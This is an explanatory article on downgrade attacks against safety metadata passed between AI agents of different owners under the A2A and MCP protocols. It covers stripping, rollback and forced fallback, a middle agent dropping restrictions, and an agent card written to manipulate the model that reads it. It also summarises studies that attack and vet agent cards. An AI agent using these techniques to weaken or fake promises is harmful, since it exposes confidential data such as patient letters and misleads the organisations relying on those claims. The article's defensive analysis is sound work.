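# Downgrade attacks on safety metadata between agents of different owners, and how to verify what the other side claims

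## What agents tell each other about their limits, and how that can be weakened

A downgrade attack makes two parties settle for weaker protection than they would have agreed on without interference. The term comes from encrypted communication, where researchers have found such attacks since the earliest versions of the protocols that protect web traffic. AI agents from different organizations now hand work to one another, along with machine-readable statements about who runs them and what limits they keep. Those statements can get lost or become outdated on the way, and an attacker can cause either.

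### Agents of different owners

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Other organizations' agents do much of the specialist work an organization needs. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one organization's agent queries its own databases, then hands billing, compliance review or document generation to agents that separate organizations operate. Until recently, every such pairing needed its own custom connection.

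Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that replaces those one-off connections. Google released it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent with a task to delegate, called the client agent, uses A2A to find a remote agent, log in, send the task and collect the result.

More than 150 organizations back the protocol, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, gives 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026. Public use looks thinner than the list of backers. When Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains, they found 310 valid agent cards. (Organizations can also share cards through private registries, which a crawl of public addresses would miss.)

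The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, such as a database or a calendar. Anthropic released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits. The remote agent in an A2A exchange will often use MCP internally to complete its task.

An A2A agent's owner uses a file called an agent card to state the agent's identity, skills, addresses and login requirements. The client agent reads the card before handing over any work. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, defines the card as a "self-describing manifest". That is a reason for caution, because the owner is describing its own agent and signing the card is optional.

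The card matters so much because the client gets little other information about the other agent. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The client gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

### A clinic and a translation firm

For example, a clinic's agent might send patient letters to a translation firm's agent. The firm claims in its agent card that its agent stores nothing, passes nothing on, and has a human approve anything it sends out. The firm sometimes uses a third company's terminology agent to decide how to translate a medical term.

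The clinic is the relying party: it must decide whether to act on someone else's claim. It may have a contract with the firm that repeats the three promises, but the protocol does not supply one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that A2A standardizes the exchange between the agents but does not cover the legal relationship between their organizations. The claim that the firm passes nothing on may still hold if the terminology agent receives a single medical term with no context, but it is false if that agent receives the full sentence, including a diagnosis.

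The firm's three promises are safety metadata, meaning machine-readable statements that travel with an agent or its messages and describe what limits apply and where things came from. The two kinds are claimed restrictions and provenance. A claimed restriction is a limit that an agent or its owner claims to follow. The firm's promises are examples, and so would be a note the clinic attaches to a letter, requiring whoever receives the letter to delete it after translation. Provenance is the record of who built, runs or instructed an agent, and of where its output came from. The clinic wants to know that the agent really belongs to the translation firm, which model drafted a translation, and whether any of the wording came from the terminology company. The firm wants to know that a request really came from the clinic.

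Restrictions and provenance depend on each other. The clinic can't rely much on a promise to store nothing until it knows who made it. Human approval can be both a restriction, when the firm promises it in the card, and provenance, when a finished letter arrives with a record of who approved it.

Neither sort has a secure home in A2A as it stands. None of the 14 fields that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list for the version 1.0 card is reserved for limits on data handling, so the firm has to put its promises into free text or into an optional extension. On provenance, engineers at the cloud data company Eon write in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough provenance for a second person to check an answer. (They would choose A2A again all the same.)

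### What a signature settles

A digital signature is a piece of data that someone computes from a text with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a given party, such as the owner of a web domain. Trust in certificates ultimately rests on a trust anchor, which is a public key or authority that the party checking them accepts in advance. The certificate authorities whose keys come with a web browser are an example. TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with https, uses certificates to show a client that it has reached the right server. It also encrypts the traffic so that nobody in between can read it or change it unnoticed.

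TLS protects a message only between the two ends of one connection. Once the firm's agent has the clinic's letter, TLS does not control what that agent forwards or leaves out. A signature stays with the text when it is forwarded, but it proves only who signed the text and that the words have not changed. An outdated card still passes the signature check, so the client can detect that it is old only if the card carries a date or version number and the client checks it.

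Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims. Red Hat's *Who’s really calling?* (2026) adds that nothing inherently ties the card's contents to the software that is actually running. The firm could therefore sign an accurate card for one agent and answer the clinic's requests with another.

### Stripping, rollback and forced fallback

*What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) describes a typical case in which an attacker on the network interferes with messages until two parties operate in a mode weaker than they "prefer and support". The paper is about TLS, where the attack weakens encryption. Between agents, it can also weaken a promise about data or the evidence behind that promise. The attack takes three forms.

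Stripping is a downgrade in which an attacker deletes protective information and its absence looks normal. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) gives an example from encryption. Two devices each advertise the methods they support, including one that should withstand quantum computers. An attacker deletes that option from the advertisements, and the devices agree on an older method that neither would have chosen. In the clinic's case, the card might arrive without the line about human approval, and the clinic's agent would have no reason to object because many legitimate cards lack that line. Defaults make stripping harder to detect. A2A treats a request without a version header as version 0.3, the older version, as Ghumare notes. A server therefore cannot tell from the absence alone whether the client is old or the request lost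 its header.

In a rollback, the attacker presents an old but validly signed statement in place of the current one. Suppose the firm introduced human approval in March and signed a new card to announce it. An attacker can still give the clinic the February card, and the signature will pass because the firm did sign it. The old statement can also contain a stronger promise than the current one. If the firm used to work alone and amended its card after taking on the terminology agent, a clinic that receives the old card sends letters it might have held back had it seen the new one.

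Fallback means retrying with an older version or fewer features after a first attempt fails. It is a sensible way to keep working with old systems, but an attacker can trigger it just by causing the failure. Web browsers once retried failed connections with older versions of TLS, and the POODLE attack exploited this. Similarly, the clinic's agent could attach its deletion note, get an error, and try again without the note. The attacker wouldn't have to tamper with any statement, because the clinic's own software would drop the protection.

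A false claim is different from a downgrade. If the translation firm has kept copies of every letter from the beginning, its promise to store nothing was untrue when it signed the card. The clinic still received the current card, complete and unaltered. Checking signatures, dates and versions cannot expose the lie, because those checks can only establish that the clinic has the statement the firm meant it to have. To find out whether the statement is true, the clinic needs evidence about the running system. Defences against downgrades are still worth having against a dishonest firm, because they commit the firm to a definite statement that someone can later test or hold it to.

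### Where the attacker can stand

An attacker on the network can read, inject, modify or drop messages. On an unprotected connection, this makes stripping, rollback and forced fallback all possible. Properly checked TLS prevents the attacker from editing a card in transit or replacing it with an old one. The attacker can still force a fallback by blocking traffic, and if the agents fall back to an unprotected connection, stripping and rollback become possible again.

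Whoever controls a registry or cache from which clients fetch cards has a similar opportunity. TLS does not help there, because it protects the connection but not the stored card. A signature by the card's owner stops edits only if the client requires one. Otherwise, the attacker can remove the signature along with the promise.

A delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which a task passes, from the first requester to the last worker. An agent in the middle of the chain has more freedom. It is a legitimate end of two separate connections, so it reads everything and writes the messages it sends on. Lotfi and colleagues describe A2A's authentication as strictly hop by hop, meaning each agent checks only its immediate neighbour. An agent in the middle can leave out a restriction, pass on an old signed statement, or report that the next agent supports only an older version. It can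 also invent claims on someone else's behalf. When the translation firm consults the terminology company, the firm's agent is in this position, so the clinic's deletion note reaches the terminology company only if the firm's agent passes it along.

The remaining source of attacks is the counterparty itself, in this case the translation firm dealing with the clinic. It is the most natural source of false claims. It can also carry out downgrades, although these fit the definition less well, since a firm that wants weaker terms would hardly have accepted stronger ones. A case should count as a downgrade if a stronger or more accurate statement exists and the firm keeps it from the clinic. Suppose an auditor certifies that the firm stores nothing, then later withdraws the certificate. If the firm keeps presenting the old certificate, that is a rollback, and if it leaves out the notice of withdrawal,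 that is stripping. The firm can also cause the fallback it wants by pretending that its agent supports only an older version. TLS doesn't prevent any of this, and the firm's own signature does little to prevent it, because the firm holds the key. A statement from someone else helps if the clinic can fetch and check it without going through the firm.

Much of the earlier research on downgrade attacks concerns the network. Alashwali and Rasmussen assume that the attacker is an outsider between two honest parties. Research on agents considers attackers who take part in the exchange. In the work of Lotfi and colleagues, the attacker can be a client, a server or an intermediary that is always logged in and follows every rule. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider a provider that is malicious from the start or has been taken over by an attacker. Remedies from TLS therefore carry over best where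 both organizations are honest and the attacker is between them.

### What has come to light so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a real case of agent safety metadata being downgraded. The evidence comes from analysis of specifications, laboratory tests and older protocols.

The closest published example is theoretical. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by agents, identifies a downgrade that is possible when a shopping agent checks the payment extension's identifier only loosely, instead of requiring an exact match with a value fixed in advance. The agent can then accept a look-alike and end up on version 0.1 of the protocol, which lacks the defences against replayed messages introduced in version 0.2. Because the switch happens before there is anything to sign, every later signature check still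 passes, and neither shopper nor merchant notices.

Lotfi and colleagues also worked from the text of a specification, in their case A2A's. They report eleven weaknesses that remain even when every party turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing. One is that a rogue agent can advertise skills it does not have, which by the distinction above is a false claim, not a downgrade.

The laboratory evidence bears only indirectly on downgrades. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues planted manipulations in copies of 60 real agent cards and asked nine language models to spot them. One category, gaps in the metadata, covered missing or contradictory fields, and the models' detection rates for it ranged from 27% to 98%. The models saw only each card as given to them, so they could notice that a card looked incomplete but not that an ordinary-looking card had once contained another promise. The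 same limit applies to the 310 cards the team collected from the open internet. Two human reviewers, going by the text alone, judged 27 suspicious and one malicious, but to find a downgrade they would have needed the version the owner meant to publish.

The field evidence of downgrade attacks comes from older protocols. Alashwali and Rasmussen analysed fifteen published attacks related to TLS, and they cite a survey that found signs of stripping at more than 41,000 mail servers, where something had corrupted the command that switches encryption on. Nobody seems to have done a similar survey for agent cards, and a successful downgrade leaves both sides with an exchange that looks normal. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. It may also reflect how few agents of different owners deal with each other in public yet.

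## What today's agent protocols carry and what they leave unchecked

Before the clinic can insist on anything, it needs to know which entries the translation firm has to put in its agent card and whether anyone else vouches for them. Protocol specifications grade their rules with capitalised keywords. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that an implementer can depart from for a good reason, and MAY a free choice. A relying party can reject an agent that breaks a MUST as faulty, but it can't conclude much when an optional item is missing. Lotfi and colleagues find that A2A states its critical security controls mostly as SHOULD or MAY.

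### The agent card, entry by entry

A2A 1.0 makes eight of the card's 14 fields mandatory. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list them as the agent's name, description and version, its interfaces, its capabilities, its default input and output formats, and its skills. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* adds that each interface needs a web address, a transport method and a protocol version, and each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and tags. Checking these fields shows that a program can read the card, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that the specification offers no binding guidance on how to judge whether a card is trustworthy.

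Most of the meaning is in the skills. The translation firm might list "medical translation" with a few sample requests and a paragraph of description, which may also contain the promise to store nothing. The firm writes all of this itself. On the clinic's side, a language model usually reads the text and decides whether to send work, so the wording can influence the decision as well as inform it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a real card for a crypto-analysis agent whose description included the instruction that it "should be the top recommendation" for such tools.

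Two optional fields cover login. One lists the methods the agent supports, such as API keys or the OAuth 2.0 standard, and the other specifies which a client has to use. These fields mainly protect the firm, which wants to know that a request comes from a paying customer. A strict login requirement doesn't show what happens to a letter after the clinic has logged in.

Extensions come closer to what the clinic needs. An extension is an addition to the protocol, identified by a web address, that anyone can define. The card's capabilities field lists the extensions an agent supports, and the owner can mark any of them as required. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists these requirement declarations among the improvements in version 1.0. Under the specification, the agent MUST return an error if a client does not declare support for a required extension. So the firm could define an extension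 for retention limits and turn away every client that doesn't declare support for it.

Marking an extension as required is the strongest support A2A offers for a claimed restriction, but only the remote agent's owner can do it. The clinic can request an extension when it sends a letter, but it can't mark one as required in the firm's card, so it has to decide for itself whether to stop when the firm's agent doesn't support it. Declared support is also only a claim, since an agent can declare the retention extension, accept the limit in the correct format and still keep the letter past that limit.

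The signature is optional too. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the specification permits owners to sign their cards (a MAY) and recommends that clients verify any signature present (a SHOULD), so an unsigned card conforms fully. The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* presents signed cards as a feature of version 1.0 for "cryptographic identity verification". A developer guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (August 2026) reported as A2A's new home, discusses unsigned cards under the heading "An unsigned agent card is a suggestion".

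Some agents also offer an extended card, which a client can fetch after logging in. The specification requires the agent to authenticate the client first and allows it to show different clients different content. This makes commercial sense, because the firm may offer hospitals terms that it doesn't publish, but it also makes checking harder. If the clinic and a neighbouring hospital compare extended cards and find different promises, the difference could be a downgrade or reflect their contracts. The clinic also can't consider a restriction that appears only in the extended card when deciding whether to log in.

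Cards can lose information without any attacker. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a "trimmed version" of the A2A card that contains only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills. It has no fields for signatures, login methods or capabilities, so it also loses the extensions listed under capabilities. A client that relies on this record can't tell whether the owner signed the original. The firm's promise to store nothing would be lost if it were in a machine-readable extension, but would survive if it were written in a skill description.

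The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* builds its data model from six basic objects: tasks, messages, agent cards, parts, artifacts (the results of a task) and extensions. None of them provides a standard way to state how long an agent keeps data, whom it shares data with, whether it trains a model on them, or whether a person approves its output. Two firms that promise the same thing will probably word it differently, so the clinic's software can't reliably compare their promises.

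### What MCP tool annotations claim

MCP has standard fields for a few claims about behaviour. An MCP server can give each tool it offers annotations, which are short labels that describe what the tool does. They entered the protocol in March 2025. The current revision of MCP dates from July 28, 2026. Lotfi and colleagues describe its release candidate as introducing a framework for extensions and a core that doesn't store sessions.

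The November 2025 text has four behavioural annotations, each with a name ending in "hint". `readOnlyHint` is a claim that a tool does not modify its environment. `destructiveHint` indicates that the tool's changes may delete or overwrite something. `idempotentHint` is a claim that repeating a call with the same input has no further effect, and `openWorldHint` indicates that the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does.

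If the server leaves the annotations out, the client should assume that the tool can modify things, may be destructive, may have further effects if called again, and deals with the outside world. Deleting a reassuring annotation therefore makes a tool look more dangerous, whereas stripping a promise from an A2A card has the opposite effect. Deleting a warning gains an attacker little, because the client falls back to these cautious defaults.

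The specification also requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It doesn't define what makes a server trusted, so the clinic still has to decide which servers to trust. An annotation from a server the clinic runs itself is useful information about that server's tools, but one from an unknown company is just another of that company's claims about itself.

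The four hints cover little of what the clinic wants to know. An operator could truthfully mark its translation tool as read-only with respect to the clinic's records and still keep every letter. `openWorldHint` bears on whether data might leave the operator's systems, but it doesn't identify a recipient or specify what the recipient may do with the data. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but that person is on the client's side, whereas the firm had promised a check by its own staff.

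| What the clinic wants to know | A2A 1.0 agent card | MCP tool annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent keep copies? | No standard field | None |
| Does it pass data on? | No standard field | `openWorldHint`, in part |
| Does a person approve what goes out? | No standard field | None |
| Can it delete or overwrite something? | No standard field | `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` |
| Who runs it? | Optional provider entry, optional signature | None |
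| Which model wrote the output? | No standard field | None |

Lotfi and colleagues describe MCP servers as subordinate providers controlled by the application that uses them, whereas remote A2A agents are independent peers. This distinction is weaker when another organization runs the MCP server. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judge that eight of their ten ways to manipulate an agent card would apply directly to MCP. They add that a server can change its list of tools during a session, so a client that checked the list at the start may later be using a different one.

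### Gaps that remain when everyone follows the rules

A2ABreak, the analysis that Lotfi and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether weak settings explain most of these problems and whether A2A would be sound if everyone signed cards, checked signatures and required login. They define full compliance as obeying every MUST and SHOULD and turning on every safeguard that is only a MAY, then look for security failures that are still possible.

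The researchers first turned the text of version 1.0.0 into a finite-state machine, a model of all the conditions an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to the next. A language model went through the specification twice, once for definitions and once for sentences containing the graded keywords. The researchers merged the two sets and checked each entry against the specification, which left them with 929 statements. Only 283 described a condition or a change of condition. Many of the others covered details such as which fields an object must have, and the researchers left them out of the model.

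From the 283, the team built a separate state machine for each of six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, task execution, interruption and termination. They then joined the machines and removed duplicates, which cut the transitions from 245 to 76, between 37 states. People checked the output between the main steps.

A language model then searched the finished machine for missing safeguards, such as a sensitive step that any client could take without an authorization check. Each candidate had to survive an attempt to refute it. The sequence of steps had to exist in the machine, and fully compliant parties had to be able to follow it. No rule of any strength could prevent the sequence, and the safeguard had to be absent from the whole specification.

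Five runs of the search produced 17 candidates, and the automated check accepted 16. Three of the researchers reviewed those 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. Confirming 11 of 15 distinct candidates gives the reported precision of 73.3%. Without the manual review, about a quarter of the accepted candidates would have been wrong.

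The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that a method finds. With 73.3% precision, an F1 score of 84.6% requires 100% recall, which means the calculation counted no missed vulnerabilities. Nobody has an independent list of A2A's vulnerabilities to check for misses, so the F1 score adds little to the precision figure.

The researchers also ran the model-building part of the method on 14 other protocols that have reference state machines. It produced 804 transitions and recovered 210 of the 297 known ones, with a language model judging which labels meant the same thing. Some of the extra transitions appear because the method exports behaviour that the reference diagrams leave out. The 87 missing ones are more worrying, because if the A2A model has similar gaps, there could be vulnerabilities in them. The count of eleven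 is therefore better read as a minimum.

The model seems worth building. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked for attacks under the same conditions, two runs produced nine candidates. All nine failed the check, most because the specification already ruled them out. A full run of A2ABreak cost about $41 in language model fees, cheap enough to repeat for each new version of the protocol.

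The eleven findings cover four of the six stages. Discovery provides no evidence for skill claims and no sound basis for trusting the keys behind card signatures. At initiation, the specification does not tie a conversation to the client that started it. Task execution has four gaps: updates can continue after a client loses access, pieces of a result lack an integrity check, simultaneous requests can conflict, and nobody has to verify the address an agent sends notifications to. The other four concern interrupted tasks, where permissions can grow too broad, the original requester's identity gets lost between agents, delegation can loop, and a paused task has no time limit.

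Of these, the skill claims, the signing keys and the lost identity bear directly on safety metadata. Some of the others, such as the missing time limit, mostly threaten availability.

For three findings, the researchers also wrote small formal models that a computer can check exhaustively, using Alloy for conversation ownership and skill claims, and TLA+ for identity across a delegation chain. Each model included A2A's existing protections, and the checker still found a violation. When the researchers added the proposed safeguard, the required property held. This is good evidence that the safeguard would close the gap as modelled. The other eight findings are based on the search and the manual review.

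The team reported its two most severe findings, the lack of conversation ownership and the loss of identity across several agents, to the project's maintainers, along with proposed fixes. A2A's Technical Steering Committee responded, and the researchers say they are working with it on the specification. They name no change the committee has adopted so far, and they do not list the skill-claim finding among those they reported.

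### Skill claims without evidence

The identifier, name, description and tags in a skill entry are all text that the agent's owner supplies. Lotfi and colleagues found no field for outside evidence and no procedure for a client to challenge the agent to demonstrate a skill, and signing the card doesn't add either one.

The specification lacks a check between reading the claim and handing over the data. An agent can therefore follow every rule, receive confidential work it cannot do, and return an invented result without causing a protocol error. The specification also provides no way to distinguish a genuine result from a fabricated one, and later agents may build on the fabricated result.

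Suppose the translation firm claims that its agent handles oncology letters. The clinic can verify that the firm signed this claim, and can partly test it by sending a made-up letter and having a doctor read the translation. But the clinic can't use a sample letter to check a claimed restriction, such as that the firm keeps no copies or that a person reviews each translation before it is returned. The paper's finding is about skills, but promises about data are even harder to verify.

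The proposed remedy is to have an outside party, called an attester, sign a statement about the skill. The statement would bind the skill to the agent's identity, its signing key and a period of validity. Clients would have to get the attester's key from a trust anchor they had already configured and ignore any key address in the card. Otherwise the firm could invent an attester and point to its own key. Under the proposal, a client MUST find a valid attestation before delegating a task that its policy marks as sensitive. The rule would also apply to extended cards.

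Agents could still choose whether to attach an attestation. The obligation falls on the client, which seems right, because the clinic knows which of its tasks are sensitive and the firm may not. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that A2A could standardize the format as an extension, without changing the core protocol.

This would give the clinic someone other than the firm to hold responsible. The clinic would still have to find an attester that understands medical translation and tests it competently, and the paper does not specify who that would be or what the test would involve. According to the paper, the attestation would not cover behaviour at run time. An agent could pass the test in March and run on a weaker model in April, with the attestation still valid.

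The lack of verification is only partly a flaw in the protocol. No file format can make its contents true, so we shouldn't expect too much from a fix in the specification. Companies also make unverified claims on their websites, and nobody blames the web's protocols for it. But a person usually reads the website before sending anyone confidential records, while A2A lets a client agent read the card and delegate without a person reviewing it. A standard place for outside evidence would at least let the client agent look for it. At present, each pair of organizations has to invent its own way to share that evidence.

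### Tests of running systems and of the cards themselves

Li and colleagues presented A2ASecBench, a set of security tests for A2A systems, at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, it has six classes of attack that span the protocol's lifecycle. Two of them concern the agent card: spoofing a card, and "capability cloaking", in which a card is misleading about what the agent can do.

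A2ABreak shows what the A2A specification permits, so its findings apply to every implementation that follows it faithfully. A2ASecBench tests whether systems withstand attacks, and a failure may come from the software being tested rather than from A2A. A developer can use A2ASecBench to find out whether a product is safer than the specification requires, but it does not supply a tool for vetting cards before use.

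Anbiaee and colleagues (2026) compare threats across MCP, A2A and two other agent protocols, Agora and ANP. Their comparison is broader than either project, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that it draws on published literature rather than direct analysis of the specifications. It can therefore show someone choosing between protocols which kinds of risk researchers have discussed, but it is weaker evidence that a specification lacks a given rule.

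Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose a vetting tool called SecCard. It checks a card's structure, applies fixed rules to catch problems such as disguised characters, and has a separate language model judge the text. That model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can't make it do anything beyond giving a wrong judgment.

The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the 600 manipulated versions of the 60 real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals. Detection of false or exaggerated skills ranged from 98% with GPT-5.5 to 13% with Mistral Nemo, a small open-weight model.

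The 310 cards from the open internet were harder. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that human reviewers classed as suspicious or malicious and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the harmless ones. Because harmless cards are far more common, more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the harmless cards, so a clinic that rejected every card it flagged would turn away nearly half of the honest firms.

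A tool like this can catch a card that tries to manipulate its reader or advertises skills unrelated to its stated purpose. It has much less evidence to work with when a false claim is modest and well written. A translation firm's card with the claim "we do not retain documents" would probably pass even if the firm did retain them.

### How many cards exist and how many owners sign them

The number of agent cards found depends heavily on where one looks. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a July 2026 search of web hosts listed in APIs.io, a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. Of 22,341 hosts, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers had a card. Only ten cards passed all of the catalogue's structural checks. Fifteen providers still had their card at an address that A2A abandoned with version 0.3, where current clients won't look.

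*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a later snapshot of the catalogue, lists 421 providers with a card, of which 258 pass the checks. By mid-November, *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (Lane, 2026) refers to 934 conformant cards. These figures suggest fast growth, but part of the increase may be due to the catalogue growing and giving more hosts to search.

The catalogue's "conformant" grade is also a problem, because its checks appear to follow the older 0.3 layout in at least two respects. Both the July article and the later snapshot fault cards for using a field called `supportedInterfaces`, which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues and specification.website both list as mandatory in version 1.0. The catalogue also expects one protocol version for the whole card, whereas version 1.0 records one for each interface. Many of the cards it grades as conformant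 declare version 0.3, and a card that follows version 1.0 correctly could fail.

This makes the catalogue hard to compare with the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found in their crawl. They kept only cards with all eight fields mandatory in version 1.0. The two counts may cover largely different cards, so adding them would not give a meaningful total. It's safer to conclude that public cards number in the hundreds or low thousands, and that a client will encounter both layouts.

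Many of these cards don't lead to an agent that could take on work like the clinic's. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, notes that most companies in a series of comparisons publish a card with one generic skill, served by their documentation host. In the July search, several of the ten conformant cards pointed to MCP servers. But public counts miss use inside companies. Lumar's *A2A agent card* lists agent platforms from Microsoft, Amazon and Google as adopters, and agents on those platforms don't need a public card.

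Figures on signing are much scarcer. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues do not report how many of their 310 cards were signed, and the APIs.io catalogue gives no count of signed cards either. The only published count seems to be in Pico's *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, which took cards from a public registry and a web search on May 9, 2026. None of the 17 cards from outside Pico's own company, AgentLair, was signed. Six declared no login method, and none offered an outside attestation or a record of past behaviour.

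AgentLair sells trust attestations, so it benefits from a bleak result, and its grades partly depend on features that A2A does not define. The F grades therefore mean little. The signature count is easier to accept, because a signature field is either there or not, but the sample is very small. Even if the 17 cards had been chosen at random, finding no signatures would be consistent with owners signing up to one card in six. Pico also left out a few cards that crashed the audit software, and adoption may have risen since May. But a clinic that refused unsigned cards on the day of the audit would have had to refuse all 17.

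## Deciding in advance what to do when safety metadata is missing

The clinic may find no partners if it insists on signed cards for everything, but if it insists on nothing, an attacker can delete any promise from a card without consequences. The clinic can avoid both problems by deciding what it needs for each kind of task before its agent contacts anyone.

### The required minimum

The required minimum is the level of protection below which a party has decided in advance not to deal. To set one, the clinic chooses which claims it needs for each task and what its agent does when a claim is missing. The agent can refuse, hand over a smaller task, or go ahead and record a warning.

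For letters that contain a diagnosis, the clinic might require a signed card, a promise to store nothing, and approval by a person. If any of these is missing, the agent doesn't send the letter, and a human translator translates it instead. For appointment reminders, the clinic might require only the signed card. Without one, the agent sends a template with no names or dates, and the clinic fills in the details after translation. Public leaflets contain nothing confidential, so the agent sends them anyway and logs any missing claim.

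Sending a smaller task is often the easiest option, because the clinic doesn't need a promise about data it never sent. But a translator may need the whole sentence to get a medical term right.

A warning protects very little when nobody is there to read it. Dukhovni and Hardaker (2015), in *SMTP Security via Opportunistic DANE TLS*, make this point about mail servers, which have no user present to decide what to do when a check fails. Even for browsers, which do have users, Hodges et al. (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, recommend offering no way to click past a security error on a site whose operator has promised encryption. An unattended agent that logs a warning and continues has accepted the weaker terms, although the log may help someone discover this later.

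The clinic should write its rule before its agent reads any cards, and ordinary software should apply it, because a language model that has just read a persuasive card might decide that a missing promise doesn't matter. The software also has to run this check before the agents settle on a version, because that is when the payment downgrade in *Beyond the Mandate* happens.

### Why a missing promise proves so little

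Stripping metadata works wherever honest parties often omit it too. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker interferes with one in every 1,000 exchanges and deletes any signature on the card. If 10% of owners sign, then out of 100,000 cards, 90,000 arrive unsigned because their owners never signed them, and 10 because the attacker removed the signature. Only about one unsigned card in 9,000 had its signature removed, so it would not make sense for a client to investigate them all.

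If 99% of owners sign, 1,000 cards arrive unsigned for innocent reasons and 99 because of the attacker. About one unsigned card in eleven then results from an attack, so investigating is worthwhile. The attacker behaves the same way in both cases, and only the rate at which honest owners leave the signature out has changed.

A client that refuses all unsigned cards doesn't need to determine why a signature is missing. But when 10% of cards are signed, it rejects 90,000 honest exchanges to stop 10 attacks. Email has had this problem for more than twenty years.

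### STARTTLS and the option to go without encryption

SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, dates from 1981 and originally had no encryption. An extension called STARTTLS added it in 2002. The sending server connects in plain text, and the receiving server replies with a list of its features. If STARTTLS is on the list, the sender sends the command and both sides switch to TLS.

Because the server offers encryption in plain text, anyone on the path can delete the offer. The sender then treats the server as an old one that doesn't support encryption and delivers the message unencrypted. Dukhovni and Hardaker point out that no security feature of TLS can prevent this, because TLS never starts.

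In *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues measured how often this happened in 2015. Their method relied on the fact that many mail servers repeat an invalid command back to the sender in an error message. On April 20, the team scanned the public internet from the University of Michigan, found 8.9 million mail servers and tried to start encryption with each. About 4.2 million did not complete the switch to encryption, and roughly one in seven of those repeated the command they had received.

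Most of the servers had received the correct command and didn't support it, but 5,756 had received something else, nearly always a row of X's. The team then found another 35,649 servers whose lists of features had been garbled in the same way, for a total of 41,405 servers in more than 190 countries.

To estimate how much mail this affected, the researchers checked what share of each country's messages to Gmail came from the affected addresses between April 20 and 27. In seven countries it was more than 20%:

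| Country | Share of mail to Gmail affected by stripping |
|---|---|
| Tunisia | 96.1% |
| Iraq | 25.6% |
| Papua New Guinea | 25.0% |
| Nepal | 24.3% |
| Kenya | 24.1% |
| Uganda | 23.3% |
| Lesotho | 20.3% |

The problem was not confined to poorer countries (Denmark's share was 3.7%), but worldwide it affected only a small fraction of mail.

The row of X's matches a documented feature of Cisco security devices, which overwrite the command so that they can inspect mail for malicious content, so these figures don't show that anyone was spying. Durumeric and colleagues note that administrators may not have known the setting exposed their users. The networks where every server was affected included those of companies, banks, universities, governments and hospitals. A hospital could therefore have been stripping encryption from its own mail while believing this improved security. Company filters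 that inspect agent traffic could plausibly strip safety metadata in the same way.

The count is also probably too low, because the team could detect stripping only where a device had overwritten the command and left a trace. If a device had simply deleted the offer, the server would have looked like one that never supported encryption. Deleting a promise from an unsigned agent card leaves no trace either, so a similar scan of agent cards would miss most stripping.

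### Where email encryption stands now

Most mail servers now encrypt when they can, but few require it. In *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email*, Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung (2025) examined test messages collected from 2,394 sending domains between February 2023 and November 2024. TLS was used by 94.6% of them, but 93.2% accepted any certificate, including one an attacker could have made. Only 1.3% always required a valid one. Participants chose to test their own mail, and Microsoft and Google handled about half of the recorded connections, so smaller operators may do worse.

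An email sender that can't verify the receiving server's certificate has much the same choices as the clinic. APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024) lists three: encrypt anyway with the untrusted certificate, send in plain text, or refuse to send. Most senders chose the first, which protects against eavesdropping but not against someone who can impersonate the receiving server. If the receiving server doesn't offer TLS, Gmail sends the message unencrypted, according to Google's *Email Encryption FAQs*.

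### What it takes to make a promise hard to delete

The web and email have several remedies, and each gives the client a reason, before it connects, to expect a protected connection. They differ in what protects the first contact, how long the promise of protection lasts, and what happens when an honest party makes a mistake.

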